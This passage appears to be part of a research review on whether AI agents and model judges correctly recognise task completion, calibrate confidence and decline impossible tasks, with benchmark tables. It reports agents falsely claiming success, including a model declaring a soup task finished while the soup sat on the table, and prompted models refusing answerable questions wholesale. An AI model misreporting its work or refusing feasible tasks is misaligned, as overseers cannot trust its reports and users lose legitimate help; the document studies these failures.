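Recent models do not seem to do much better than this on unfamiliar footage. *The Flip Test* (2026) asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to name the outcome shown in each of 600 computer-generated videos, such as whether an object fitted into a hole. Its answers matched the human label for 79% of the videos. This figure is in the same range as the others but isn't directly comparable with them, because the test offers several possible answers, including "unclear".

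### Recognising progress in games

In a game version of the task, a model has to recognise that a player has reached an intermediate goal. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, tested this in MiniHack, a simplified version of the dungeon game NetHack. The player has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The models saw two consecutive screens, drawn in text characters, and the action between them, then stated whether the player had reached either goal.

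A human annotator had labelled the same 256 pairs of screens. The player had reached a goal in 171 of them. The models saw the full game screen in one version and a nine-by-nine square of cells around the player in the other.

Pignatelli and colleagues mainly give F1 scores, which combine the share of reported goals that were real with the share of real goals that the model reported. The table adds balanced accuracy, calculated from their counts.

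| Model | F1, full screen | F1, cropped | Balanced accuracy, full screen | Balanced accuracy, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Command R | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

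The results don't firmly support either of the study's conclusions, that the models were generally effective and that cropping helped. Two thirds of the pairs contain a reached goal, so a program that always reported success would get an F1 of 0.80, higher than any model in the table. By balanced accuracy, most models did better than guessing, but not by much.

Cropping the screens raised F1 for five of the seven models, but average balanced accuracy stayed at about 0.66. Some models mainly reported reached goals more often. For example, Gemma 1.1 7B wrongly reported a reached goal in 10 of the 85 pairs without one when shown full screens, and in 33 when shown cropped screens.

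In a harder version, the models had to propose the intermediate goals themselves. Llama 3 70B reached an F1 of 0.82 on full screens, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe as close to human performance. But it also reported a reached goal in 66 of the 85 pairs where the annotator saw none. Some of those reports may have been correct, because the model could count walking to the key as a goal and the annotator did not. The test doesn't show how many of the 66 were wrong judgements and how many came from this difference in what counted as a goal.

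*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger test, uses a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters to score videos of agents playing 5,734 independently made games. The model reports visible events, such as a higher score or a new level, and a fixed rule converts them into one of five levels of progress. The model is told to answer "false" when uncertain, which should reduce any bias towards reporting success.

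The researchers checked the judge against six people on 60 videos. It agreed with them on 84.4% of the yes-or-no questions about events, while three other models agreed on 77.9% to 83.9%. Its progress rating was within one step of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, almost as often as two people's ratings were within one step of each other (93.0%).

That measure is lenient, however, because the agents usually made little progress, with an average level below 1 in every genre on the larger of the two game sites. A judge that always answered 1 would be within one step of every rating of 0, 1 or 2. The agreement on events may also be inflated if victories are rare, because a video without a victory screen is easy to label correctly. Varghese and colleagues show that the judge can rank large groups of runs roughly as people would, but not that it can tell whether a particular player has won.

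Judges may do better if they can look for evidence themselves. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test with 34 adventure games, the judge takes over the game where the player stopped. It can open a notebook, for example, to see how many suspects the player has found. As the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with human judges on 94% of 300 samples. It worked from a list of specific milestones, so some of this agreement may come from clearer questions. It had more trouble counting several items at once.

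### What a watcher's accuracy implies for an agent that judges itself

Andrade and colleagues found a lean towards reporting success in models that had not performed the task and did not see the agent's text. An agent that wrongly reports its own success may therefore be making the same error an outside judge would make with the same images, rather than showing a bias towards its own work.

An agent can read images well and still make false claims, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in VIGIL. A test using recordings would have given it a high score without revealing this problem. It also wouldn't show that some agents in VIGIL carried on after reaching the goal, because a model judging a finished recording never has to decide when to stop.

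An agent judging its own attempt may also have evidence that a model shown a recording lacks. The agent can move closer to an object, and a robot may receive signals from its grippers. Four of the collections in FailBench include recordings of force or sound, but the models received only images. Their poor results on contact may therefore underestimate how well an agent would do if it could sense whether it was holding something.

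A model that accurately judges silent robot videos may still be misled by an agent's persuasive account of the same attempt. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, false successes by software agents follow a recognisable pattern of behaviour that judges tend to reward.

The scores most directly help estimate how much a second opinion would improve accuracy. The invented agent in the first section made 57 true claims of success and 56 false ones. A judge that was right 78% of the time on both kinds would accept about 44 of the true claims and 12 of the false ones. The share of accepted claims that are true would rise from about half to 78%, but the judge would also reject about 13 real successes.

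This calculation assumes that the agent and the judge make unrelated mistakes. A hidden object or a peg that is almost in place could mislead both, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The RUIBench result still gives some reason to expect a benefit, because the fresh copy of Astra caught most of Astra's false claims on tasks where the final images could show the outcome.

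## How prompt wording, answer format, model size and reasoning change the judgement

Whether an agent judges its own task complete depends partly on how researchers word the question, which answers they allow and which version of a model they use. Deleting two sentences from a prompt more than halved one model's score on questions about whether an object was open or closed, or on or off. Turning on another model's thinking mode made it report completion far more often, both correctly and falsely. Larger models are better at recognising plainly visible outcomes, but not consistently better at deciding when to stop.

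### Strict and mild exit instructions

Lu and colleagues wrote a mild and a strict version of each prompt that lets an agent stop early in their text environments. Under the mild exit instruction, the agent should choose EXIT if "you believe the environment is complete, your task is finished" and no more attempts are necessary. Under the strict one, it should end the task "without delay" as soon as the environment "appears complete or no further progress is likely". The strict version requires less certainty and lets the agent exit when it is stuck.

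In early trials, the strict version of the separate YES/NO check made Llama3.1-70B exit too easily, so Lu and colleagues gave it the mild version. They gave each model the wording that suited it and did not report its results with the other. For the exit instruction, both larger models received the strict wording and both smaller ones the mild wording, so a difference between the larger and smaller models could come from size or from wording.

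The table converts success rates into the number of tasks solved out of 416. Each percentage is the drop in a model's solved tasks relative to its total with no exit option.

| Model | No exit | Exit instruction | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 41 (−16%), mild | 30 (−39%), strict |
| Llama3.1-8B | 93 | 77 (−17%), mild | 54 (−42%), strict |
| Mistral-24B | 158 | 107 (−32%), strict | 129 (−18%), strict |
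| Llama3.1-70B | 222 | 170 (−23%), strict | 196 (−12%), mild |

Models lost a larger share of solved tasks with each of the five strict prompts than with any of the three mild ones, although the closest two figures are only a point apart. Mistral-24B had strict wording in both the instruction and the check, and lost more with the instruction. The two small models lost much more with the check, which suggests that its strict wording caused the larger loss. But small models may also be worse at answering such a check, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

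### Removing two warnings from VIGIL's prompt

Chen and colleagues changed the prompt wording but kept the model the same, which makes their test easier to interpret. VIGIL's normal prompt contains two warnings against unsupported claims. The first is that seeing an object, being near it or attempting an action is not enough to report success. The second is that the agent should not claim completion because a scene looks plausible when the task requires a change in the world. They deleted both warnings and reran 20 open configurations on the same 1,000 episodes.

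Removing the warnings changed benchmark success (*B*, the share of episodes in which the agent both reached the goal and reported it correctly) by at most 4.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the warnings did not cause the broad patterns of false and missing reports. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, ended 68.2% of episodes without a report when it had no warnings and 66.1% when it had them.

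Scores changed much more in state verification, where the agent only has to report whether an object is open or closed, or on or off, than they did overall. Without the warnings, Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 47.2% to 20.0%, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 51.2% to 71.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B stayed at about 88%.

Without the warnings, Qwen3-VL-4B's correct reports of the object's state fell from 59 to 25, although the state was observable at the end of 96 episodes, compared with 93 with the warnings. Worse vision probably doesn't explain the drop. Guessing between the two possible words should be right in about half of the observable cases, but the model was right in only 26%, so it must often have used some other word or not reported at all. The warnings concern success and completion, so removing them may have changed which kind of answer the model treated as required.

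Qwen3-VL-32B gained 25 correct reports in state verification and a net 23 in the other families. MiMo-Embodied-7B correctly reported success in 50.4% of pixel-grounding episodes, up from 34.4%, although it clicked on the right object about as often as before. Both models often made no report under the normal prompt, so the warnings may have made them report too rarely, but InternVL's failure to report had some other cause.

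The overall changes in the two Qwen models are unlikely to be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated the normal test, *B* differed between runs by about 0.4 points for the 4B model and 1 point for the 32B model. Removing the warnings lowered *B* by 3.1 points for the 4B model and raised it by 4.8 points for the 32B model.

However, *B* does not count false successes, which the warnings are meant to prevent, so it is a poor measure of whether they work. Chen and colleagues do not report false successes for the shortened prompt, and did not test it on closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which made the most false claims. It is therefore unclear whether such warnings reduce false claims. They don't prevent all of them, since Claude Opus 5.5 was given a similar warning and still declared its soup task finished while the soup was on the table.

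### Asking a different question about the same image

Wording can also change what a model has to work out. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, three questions about images taken after a robot arm had tried to move an object or a drawer.

When asked directly whether the expected state held, for instance whether the drawer was open, LLaVA answered correctly 57.5% of the time. When it first had to describe the spatial relations between the objects, it answered correctly 66.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 29.2% when LLaVA instead saw the robot's whole plan and had to choose the next step. Choosing the step after the one just attempted counted as a verdict of success, and any other choice counted as failure.

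Zheng and colleagues collected 142 samples, but their percentages fit a test on 106. If 106 were tested, the spatial description added nine correct answers, which could be chance. The drop to 29.2% is too large to be chance. Choosing the next step requires the model to follow a plan as well as judge an image, and a mistake in either gives the wrong verdict. LLaVA is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effect no longer applies, but the same problem can arise whenever a harness derives a verdict from the agent's next action.

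### What changes with model size

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the drop in success rate did not shrink steadily as models got larger. On BabyAI, the strict check cut Llama3.1-8B's success rate from 41.1% to 16.1% and its average episode from 27.1 steps to 6.6. But on ALFWorld, the strict exit instruction also cut the success rate of the much larger Mistral-24B, from 58.2% to 31.3%.

The fairest size comparison in that study is between the two Mistral models, because both received the strict check. The 7B model lost 39% of the tasks it had been able to solve, and the 24B model lost 18%. The larger model barely dropped on ALFWorld (58.2% to 57.5%) but fell from 15.6% to 3.3% on ScienceWorld. It seems to have judged better overall but still to have abandoned long experiments far too soon.

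VIGIL gives more detail because it separates false reports from missing ones. The table shows percentages for three sizes of Qwen3-VL, averaged over two runs. *W* is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 30.9 | 25.8 | 51.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.9 | 25.3 | 63.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.0 | 19.4 | 25.8 | 45.0 |
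| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking mode | 24.1 | 17.6 | 57.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking mode | 22.0 | 18.8 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 28.8 | 23.8 | 42.0 | 20.0 |

Without thinking mode, the 32B model made fewer than half as many false reports as the 8B model but had almost nine times as many silent endings. The combined share of episodes with either error hardly changed, rising from 68.3% to 70.8%. The 8B model reported about 94% of the goals it reached, but the 32B model reported only half. Larger size would therefore look like a large improvement or a large decline, depending on whether a developer measured only false reports or only missed completions.

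This shift from false reports to silence did not appear in the newer Qwen3.5 family, where false reports rose from 16.6% at 9B to 25.8% at 27B and silent endings stayed at about 31%. Some of that rise may come from the 27B model's better control of the interface, because the 9B model made so many invalid actions that the program cut off 28% of its episodes in one run.

Such errors mostly disappear in larger models. Qwen3-VL-2B reached the limit on invalid actions in 98.8% of episodes, so VIGIL could not measure its judgement.

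A model judging recordings does not have to act, so tests on recordings show more directly how model size affects the judgement of an outcome. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues tested thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at three sizes. This table gives balanced accuracy overall and for two of the robot collections.

| Model | Average | Deliberate mistakes | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
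| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The gain from 2B to 8B was large on average and very large for the deliberate mistakes, many of which are easy to see. On assembly, where success depends on whether small parts have made contact, all three models performed close to chance.

Even among current frontier models, a higher-tier model does not always judge its own progress more accurately. In the household tasks of EmbodiedMonitor, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra judged its progress more accurately than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurately than Claude Sonnet 5.5, although Sol and Sonnet are nominally more capable. Terra and Haiku also completed more of the tasks, which may explain why their judgements were more accurate. With 100 tasks per model, this is not strong evidence that lower-tier models are better judges, but it is a good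 reason not to choose a judge by tier alone.

Larger models take fewer invalid actions and misread clearly visible outcomes less often. In these tests, they were not reliably better at judging contact, and size had no consistent effect on whether an agent stopped at the right moment. The most likely reason is that stopping depends on how a model weighs reporting too early against taking another action, and training can shift that balance in either direction.

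### Thinking before answering

Qwen3-VL's thinking mode has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This raised the 32B model's *B* from 19.4% to 23.8%, but lowered the 4B model's from 25.8% to 17.6% and the 8B model's from 25.3% to 18.8%. The gain at 32B is the least certain of the three results, because the two runs with thinking mode differed by over 5 points.

The agent reached fewer goals with thinking mode on at every model size. The 32B model still improved because it correctly reported 83% of the goals it reached, compared with 50% without thinking mode. The smaller models already reported most of the goals they reached without thinking mode, and turning it on lowered that share.

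Thinking also made the 32B model report more often when it had failed, and its false reports rose from 25.8% to 42.0% of episodes. On the tasks outside state verification, thinking improved the model's judgement, raising balanced accuracy from 0.59 to 0.74, but a smaller share of its success claims was true (38% against 45%) because it reached fewer goals.

In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B wrote longer reasoning when its verdict was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464 when it was right. In their abstract, they take this as a sign that more reasoning effort does not correct the bias towards reporting success.

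The comparison does not show that extra reasoning hurts accuracy. Hard recordings probably cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the same pattern would appear even if extra reasoning helped with each recording. A better test would give the model the same recordings with different amounts of reasoning. The count does show that Gemma's errors do not come from reasoning less on difficult cases.

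The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In the screenshot test by Andrade and colleagues, GPT-5 recognised more failures when it first described a correct attempt, which gave it something specific to compare with the recording.

### Asking how likely success is

A yes-or-no answer gives a near-certain judgement and a guess the same form. Researchers use several methods to recover the difference.

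In the simplest method, the model writes its confidence as a number, for example "90%". This works with any model, but the number is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

Another method uses token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next words. For example, it might assign 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". Developers of closed models do not always make these values available.

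Entropy combines the probabilities of all the possible answers into one measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one answer and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. With two answers, entropy falls as the probability of the chosen answer rises above one half, so entropy and this probability rank the judgements in the same order. The rankings can differ when there are more than two answers.

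A confidence score can be good in two separate respects. It is well calibrated if judgements made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. Researchers sort the judgements into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b *p*_b |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|,

where *p*_b is the share of judgements in bin *b*, acc(*b*) the share of those that are right, and conf(*b*) their average confidence. A model that states 90% every time and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

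The confidence score should also be higher for right judgements than for wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

If the model in the example stated 60% every time instead, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5, so its confidence would still be useless for deciding which claims to check.

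### Results from older models

Zheng and colleagues compared all three signals on LLaVA's verdicts. For each signal, they removed the least certain answers step by step, measured the accuracy of the rest, and took the area under the resulting curve. An uninformative signal should give an area close to the model's overall accuracy.

For the direct question, token probability and entropy both scored 0.65, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 57.5%, so they carried some information. With the spatial description, both scored 0.68, hardly an improvement on the ordinary accuracy of 66.0%. Identical scores are expected because the two measures rank yes-or-no answers in the same order.

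Stated confidence did worst. Its areas were 0.44 and 0.50, below LLaVA's ordinary accuracy on the answers that came with a confidence. Removing the answers with the lowest stated confidence therefore tended to make the rest less accurate. LLaVA also gave a usable confidence only 46% of the time for the direct question and 69% with the spatial description.

Zheng and colleagues then let a robot ask a person whenever the entropy of LLaVA's verdict was too high. While someone interfered with its work, the robot completed 70% to 80% of its attempts at three tasks, compared with 10% to 50% when it used every verdict from LLaVA. The person it asked supplied 22% to 32% of the judgements.

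Filtering out uncertain verdicts can't explain all of that gain. In the drawer-opening task, only 25.8% of LLaVA's verdicts were right without help. If the robot had passed the most uncertain 21.8% of verdicts to a person, and all of them had been wrong, the accuracy of the rest would have been 25.8 / 78.2, or 33%. Zheng and colleagues report 76%. LLaVA must have faced different, easier situations in the runs with human help, perhaps because the person's answers kept the robot from getting into difficult ones.

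*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studied how confident agents said they were while playing Minecraft. It tested GPT-4V and two open models adapted to the game, MineLLM and STEVE, on 30 tasks that ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. The study compared the agents' confidence in what they saw with the game's own data, and their confidence in the actions they planned with the task's success rate. The agents were not asked whether they had finished the task, so the results are only indirect evidence about completion claims.

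One study compared a plain request for confidence with four more elaborate ones. The table shows three of the five: the plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request to make a plan first.

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, step by step | ECE, plan first | AUROC, plain | AUROC, step by step | AUROC, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
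| STEVE | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| MineLLM | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Asking a model to review an earlier answer, or to list several possible answers with a probability for each, also worked better than the plain request, but usually by a smaller margin. The models ranked in the same order under every request, and MineLLM did worse with each of them than GPT-4V did with the plain one.

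The results point in the same direction for all three models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Yu and colleagues also tested three other techniques, such as having the agent look at a scene from another angle, repeating each between 0 and 15 times. At zero repetitions the agent has used none of them, so the three calibration errors should be equal, but they were 0.18, 0.23 and 0.25. That 0.07 spread between identical methods is more than half the size of GPT-4V's improvement from step-by-step reasoning.

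### Confidence in current models

Yang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence because they asked current models about the state of their own tasks. Eight models each attempted the same 100 household tasks, in which the simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress. The model received an image and a text record of its own condition and the visible objects. Before every action, it listed the requirements it had met so far, and after the episode it listed those that were met at the end. With each list, it gave the probability that the list was exactly right.

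All eight models were generally overconfident. Late in an episode, they overestimated how much of the task was complete by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The calibration error of their final assessments ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. These assessments were more accurate than the models' forecasts before the episode, but also more confident.

Their confidence was still informative. The table gives the AUROC for judgements of what the agent has completed so far, whether its last action helped, and what it had completed when the episode ended.

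| Model | Progress so far | Effect of last action | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

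For six of the eight models, a correct final assessment had higher confidence than a wrong one more than 80% of the time. Each episode has only one final assessment, so the small differences among these six models could be due to chance. A person who reviewed the least confident assessments first would find errors much faster than someone who picked episodes at random.

The exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose average confidence in its current progress stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% throughout an episode, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

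All the models were worse at detecting when they had misjudged a single action, and such errors carry over into later judgements. When a model reported progress, its confidence that it would complete the task usually rose, even if the report was false. For example, the agent that ate an eggplant and counted it as bread could have become more confident because of that mistake. The increase was smaller after a false report than after a true one.

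A simple correction can remove much of the overconfidence. Yang and colleagues replaced each stated probability *q* with

*q*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*q*) + *b*),

where logit(*q*) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), σ is its inverse, and *a* and *b* are two numbers fitted to other tasks with known outcomes. This lowered the calibration error for every model and every kind of judgement. But because *a* cannot be negative, the formula never moves a less confident judgement above a more confident one. It can tell a user how far to trust a statement of 95%, but it cannot help a model that states 95% for right and wrong judgements alike.

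After correction, Gemini's judgements of its last action had a calibration error of only 0.03%, although its confidence had barely distinguished right judgements from wrong ones. The error was low because all the judgements fell into one confidence bin that matched Gemini's average accuracy. *CalVLA* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, also separates calibration from the ability to distinguish right from wrong, and notes that the probabilities behind a controller's actions need not predict whether the task succeeds.

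### Training a model to state its chances

The early finding that stated confidence is the weakest signal does not hold for every model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, TextWorld text games and WebShop, a simulated online shop, and had it state before each result how likely the episode was to succeed.

Before training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 in the three environments, close to guessing, and entropy predicted success better in all three. Some of this weakness came from the answer format. In one WebShop test, only 8% of the untrained model's replies gave a confidence in the required form, and the scoring program treated every missing value as 50%. When almost all the values are identical, the AUROC has to be near 0.5, regardless of what the model could have reported.

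Hathidara then rewarded the model according to the outcome of the whole episode. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main reward for confidence is

*r* = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* = *p*. A model with a 20% chance of success gets the highest expected reward by stating 20%, so this reward, unlike VIGIL's *B*, does not favour claiming success every time.

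After training on recorded episodes, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop. Stated confidence now predicted success better than entropy. Entropy had become misleading in TextWorld and WebShop, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43, because training made the model's word choices more certain on steps that led to failure.

These scores overstate how well the model understood its situation. A predictor that used only the step number and reply length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model in two of the three environments. Unsuccessful episodes tend to last longer, so a late step is itself a sign of failure. When Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the trained model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. The model had therefore learned something beyond these two cues, though not much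 in ALFWorld.

Training a live agent in ALFWorld reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The AUROC in the first three steps rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with a rise of 0.02 for an agent trained only to use the right format.

The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. It could often recognise these at the first step, before acting, but had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help a developer decide which tasks to give to a person or a stronger model, but it is weaker evidence that a particular attempt has worked.

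## Recognising that a task is impossible or that progress has stopped

Language models that plan for robots usually go ahead with impossible instructions unless their prompt invites them to refuse. Such a prompt makes them reject far more impossible tasks, but it can also make them reject tasks they could have done. There is much less evidence on whether an agent notices that it is repeating itself without progress.

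An agent may have good reason to give up in three situations. The task may be impossible for any agent, such as fetching a cup from a kitchen that has none. It may be possible but beyond this agent, for example if the cup is on a shelf that the robot's arm can't reach. Or the agent may be able to do the task but be stuck, repeatedly opening the same empty cupboard.

We can define the distinction precisely with two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that this agent completes the task from its current state in its remaining steps, and *q* the chance that the best available agent would.

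- The task is impossible if *q* is zero from the start.
- The task is beyond this agent if *q* is high but *p* is zero from the start.
- The agent is stuck if *p* began well above zero and has fallen close to zero, while *q* is still high.

Each judgement needs different evidence. The agent has to search the kitchen before concluding that there is no cup, since a single view can't rule one out. To know that a shelf is out of reach, it needs information about its own body or its record on similar tasks. To notice a loop, it has to compare its recent actions with the changes they produced.

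A test that contains only impossible tasks can't show whether an agent recognises them, because an agent that always gave up would score 100%. Researchers therefore need to include possible tasks too and report how often the agent wrongly gives up on them.

### Questions with and without an answer

The clearest figures on both errors come from questions about indoor scenes rather than from tasks. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that the agent should decline. The second set includes a question about what is inside a closed box and one about a teddy bear on a bed that has no teddy bear. GPT-4o judged whether each reply counted as declining.

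Wu and colleagues report recall *R*, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and precision *P*, the share of its refusals that were right. Because the two sets of questions are equal in size, the share of answerable questions that the model wrongly declined is

wrongful refusal rate = *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *R* is 44.1% and *P* is 91.7%, which gives a wrongful refusal rate of 4.0%. The table lists rates calculated with the same formula for other models. All except the last were only prompted (given instructions but no further training for this purpose). HM-EQA is an agent that explores a building before it answers.

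| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31% | 4% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 22% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | 9% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coarse refusal prompt | 76% | 58% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-grained refusal prompt | 62% | 41% | 0.60 |
| HM-EQA | 27% | 21% | 0.53 |
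| HM-EQA, coarse refusal prompt | 82% | 65% | 0.58 |
| HM-EQA, fine-grained refusal prompt | 99% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 83% | 10% | 0.87 |

Prompts that encouraged Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline made it decline both answerable and unanswerable questions more often, and left its balanced accuracy at about 0.60. With the fine-grained prompt, HM-EQA declined 183 of 184 unanswerable questions, but it also declined all 184 answerable ones. Humans declined 91% of the unanswerable questions. In the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, a hint that some tasks might be unachievable also led a model to reject tasks it could have done.

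Fine-tuning seems to have worked much better, but the fine-tuned model barely used the images. When Wu and colleagues trained a version with random images, it scored almost the same. A simple classifier given only the text of the questions caught 85% of the unanswerable ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the answerable ones. Words such as "who" were strong clues that a question had no answer. Mixing possible and impossible cases therefore isn't enough if the wording reveals which is which. A better test would ask the same question in a scene that contains the answer and in one that doesn't.

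Many of the unanswerable questions are ambiguous or depend on taste, so they don't correspond to impossible tasks. Questions that assume something false, such as the one about the missing teddy bear, are the closest match. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 40% of these and GPT-5 declined 13%, while humans declined 94%.

### Instructions that do not fit the scene

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) kept the instruction and changed the scene, so the wording would not reveal that the task was impossible. It gave 12 prompted models a household task and a written list of the objects present, and asked for the goals that a robot should achieve. The most extreme version replaced all the objects with those from an unrelated scene, so a model might have to wash clothes in a room with only a table, a cupboard and a plate. The right response was to refuse or return an empty plan.

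They measured refusals for five of the larger models in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned an empty plan 74% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43%, Llama 3.3 70B 19% and Mistral Large 17%. These figures are too favourable because they leave out every response in which the model invented an object, and models often did so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans, for example, mentioned 40% of the missing objects.

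Models that did not make something up often substituted something else. For example, when one model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had none, it turned on the shower.

When Chakraborty and colleagues removed only some of the objects a task needed, refusal rates fell to between 3% and 20%. Not refusing is less clearly a mistake in these cases, because a plan to put the clothes in the washing machine may be more useful than no plan, even if the soap is missing.

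Telling a model exactly which objects were missing helped, but did not solve the problem. In the unrelated scenes, Qwen-14B mentioned 71% of the missing objects before this correction and 42% after it. The study doesn't report how often the models made the opposite error of refusing possible tasks.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with photographs from robot datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. About a third of the instructions are ambiguous or depend on the user's preferences. The table groups the rest by why the robot should not act and gives the share that each model declined.

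| Model | Impossible for any robot | Needs an ability this robot lacks | Already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 45% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 18% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16% | 9% | 8% |

The first group includes contradictory demands, such as handing over a block without touching it, and requests for absent objects. In the last group, the goal is already met, as when the user asks the robot to turn off a monitor that is already off. A robot that presses the power button anyway may turn the monitor on. Models other than Llama did worst on this group.

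The default prompt told the models to respond as a robot "attempting to complete the task", which probably discouraged refusals. When Yeke and colleagues added a list of reasons to decline, Gemini Robotics ER's overall refusal rate rose from 18% to 91% on a sample of 1,000 instructions, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15% to 88%. But the benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so the models may have recognised the problems or just become more reluctant to do anything, as HM-EQA did when a prompt made it decline everything.

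More reasoning reduced how often GPT-5.4 Mini declined, from 14% overall without reasoning to 10% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning helps models construct workarounds. Wu and colleagues found that thinking mode lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of correct refusals but also cut its wrongful refusals by more than half, so it may have made the model less willing to refuse in general.

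A single photograph is also weak evidence that an object is missing. In 287 of the cases that counted against GPT-5.4, the model proposed looking for the object and then picking it up, which would often be right in a real house.

### Searching before giving up

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell when the object it was sent to find is missing. The agent starts somewhere in a scanned building and must go to a particular room, look for the object and answer FOUND or NOT-FOUND. The test used 718 pairs of instructions from buildings absent from the training data. Both instructions in a pair have the same starting point and room, but one names an object that is in the room and the other names a plausible object that isn't.

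DUET is a trained navigation model, and the next three agents are prompted language models. ROAM uses a trained navigator to find the room and a prompted language model to search it. The last column is the share of episodes with a right answer in the right room, divided by the share in which the agent reached that room.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once in the room |
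|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
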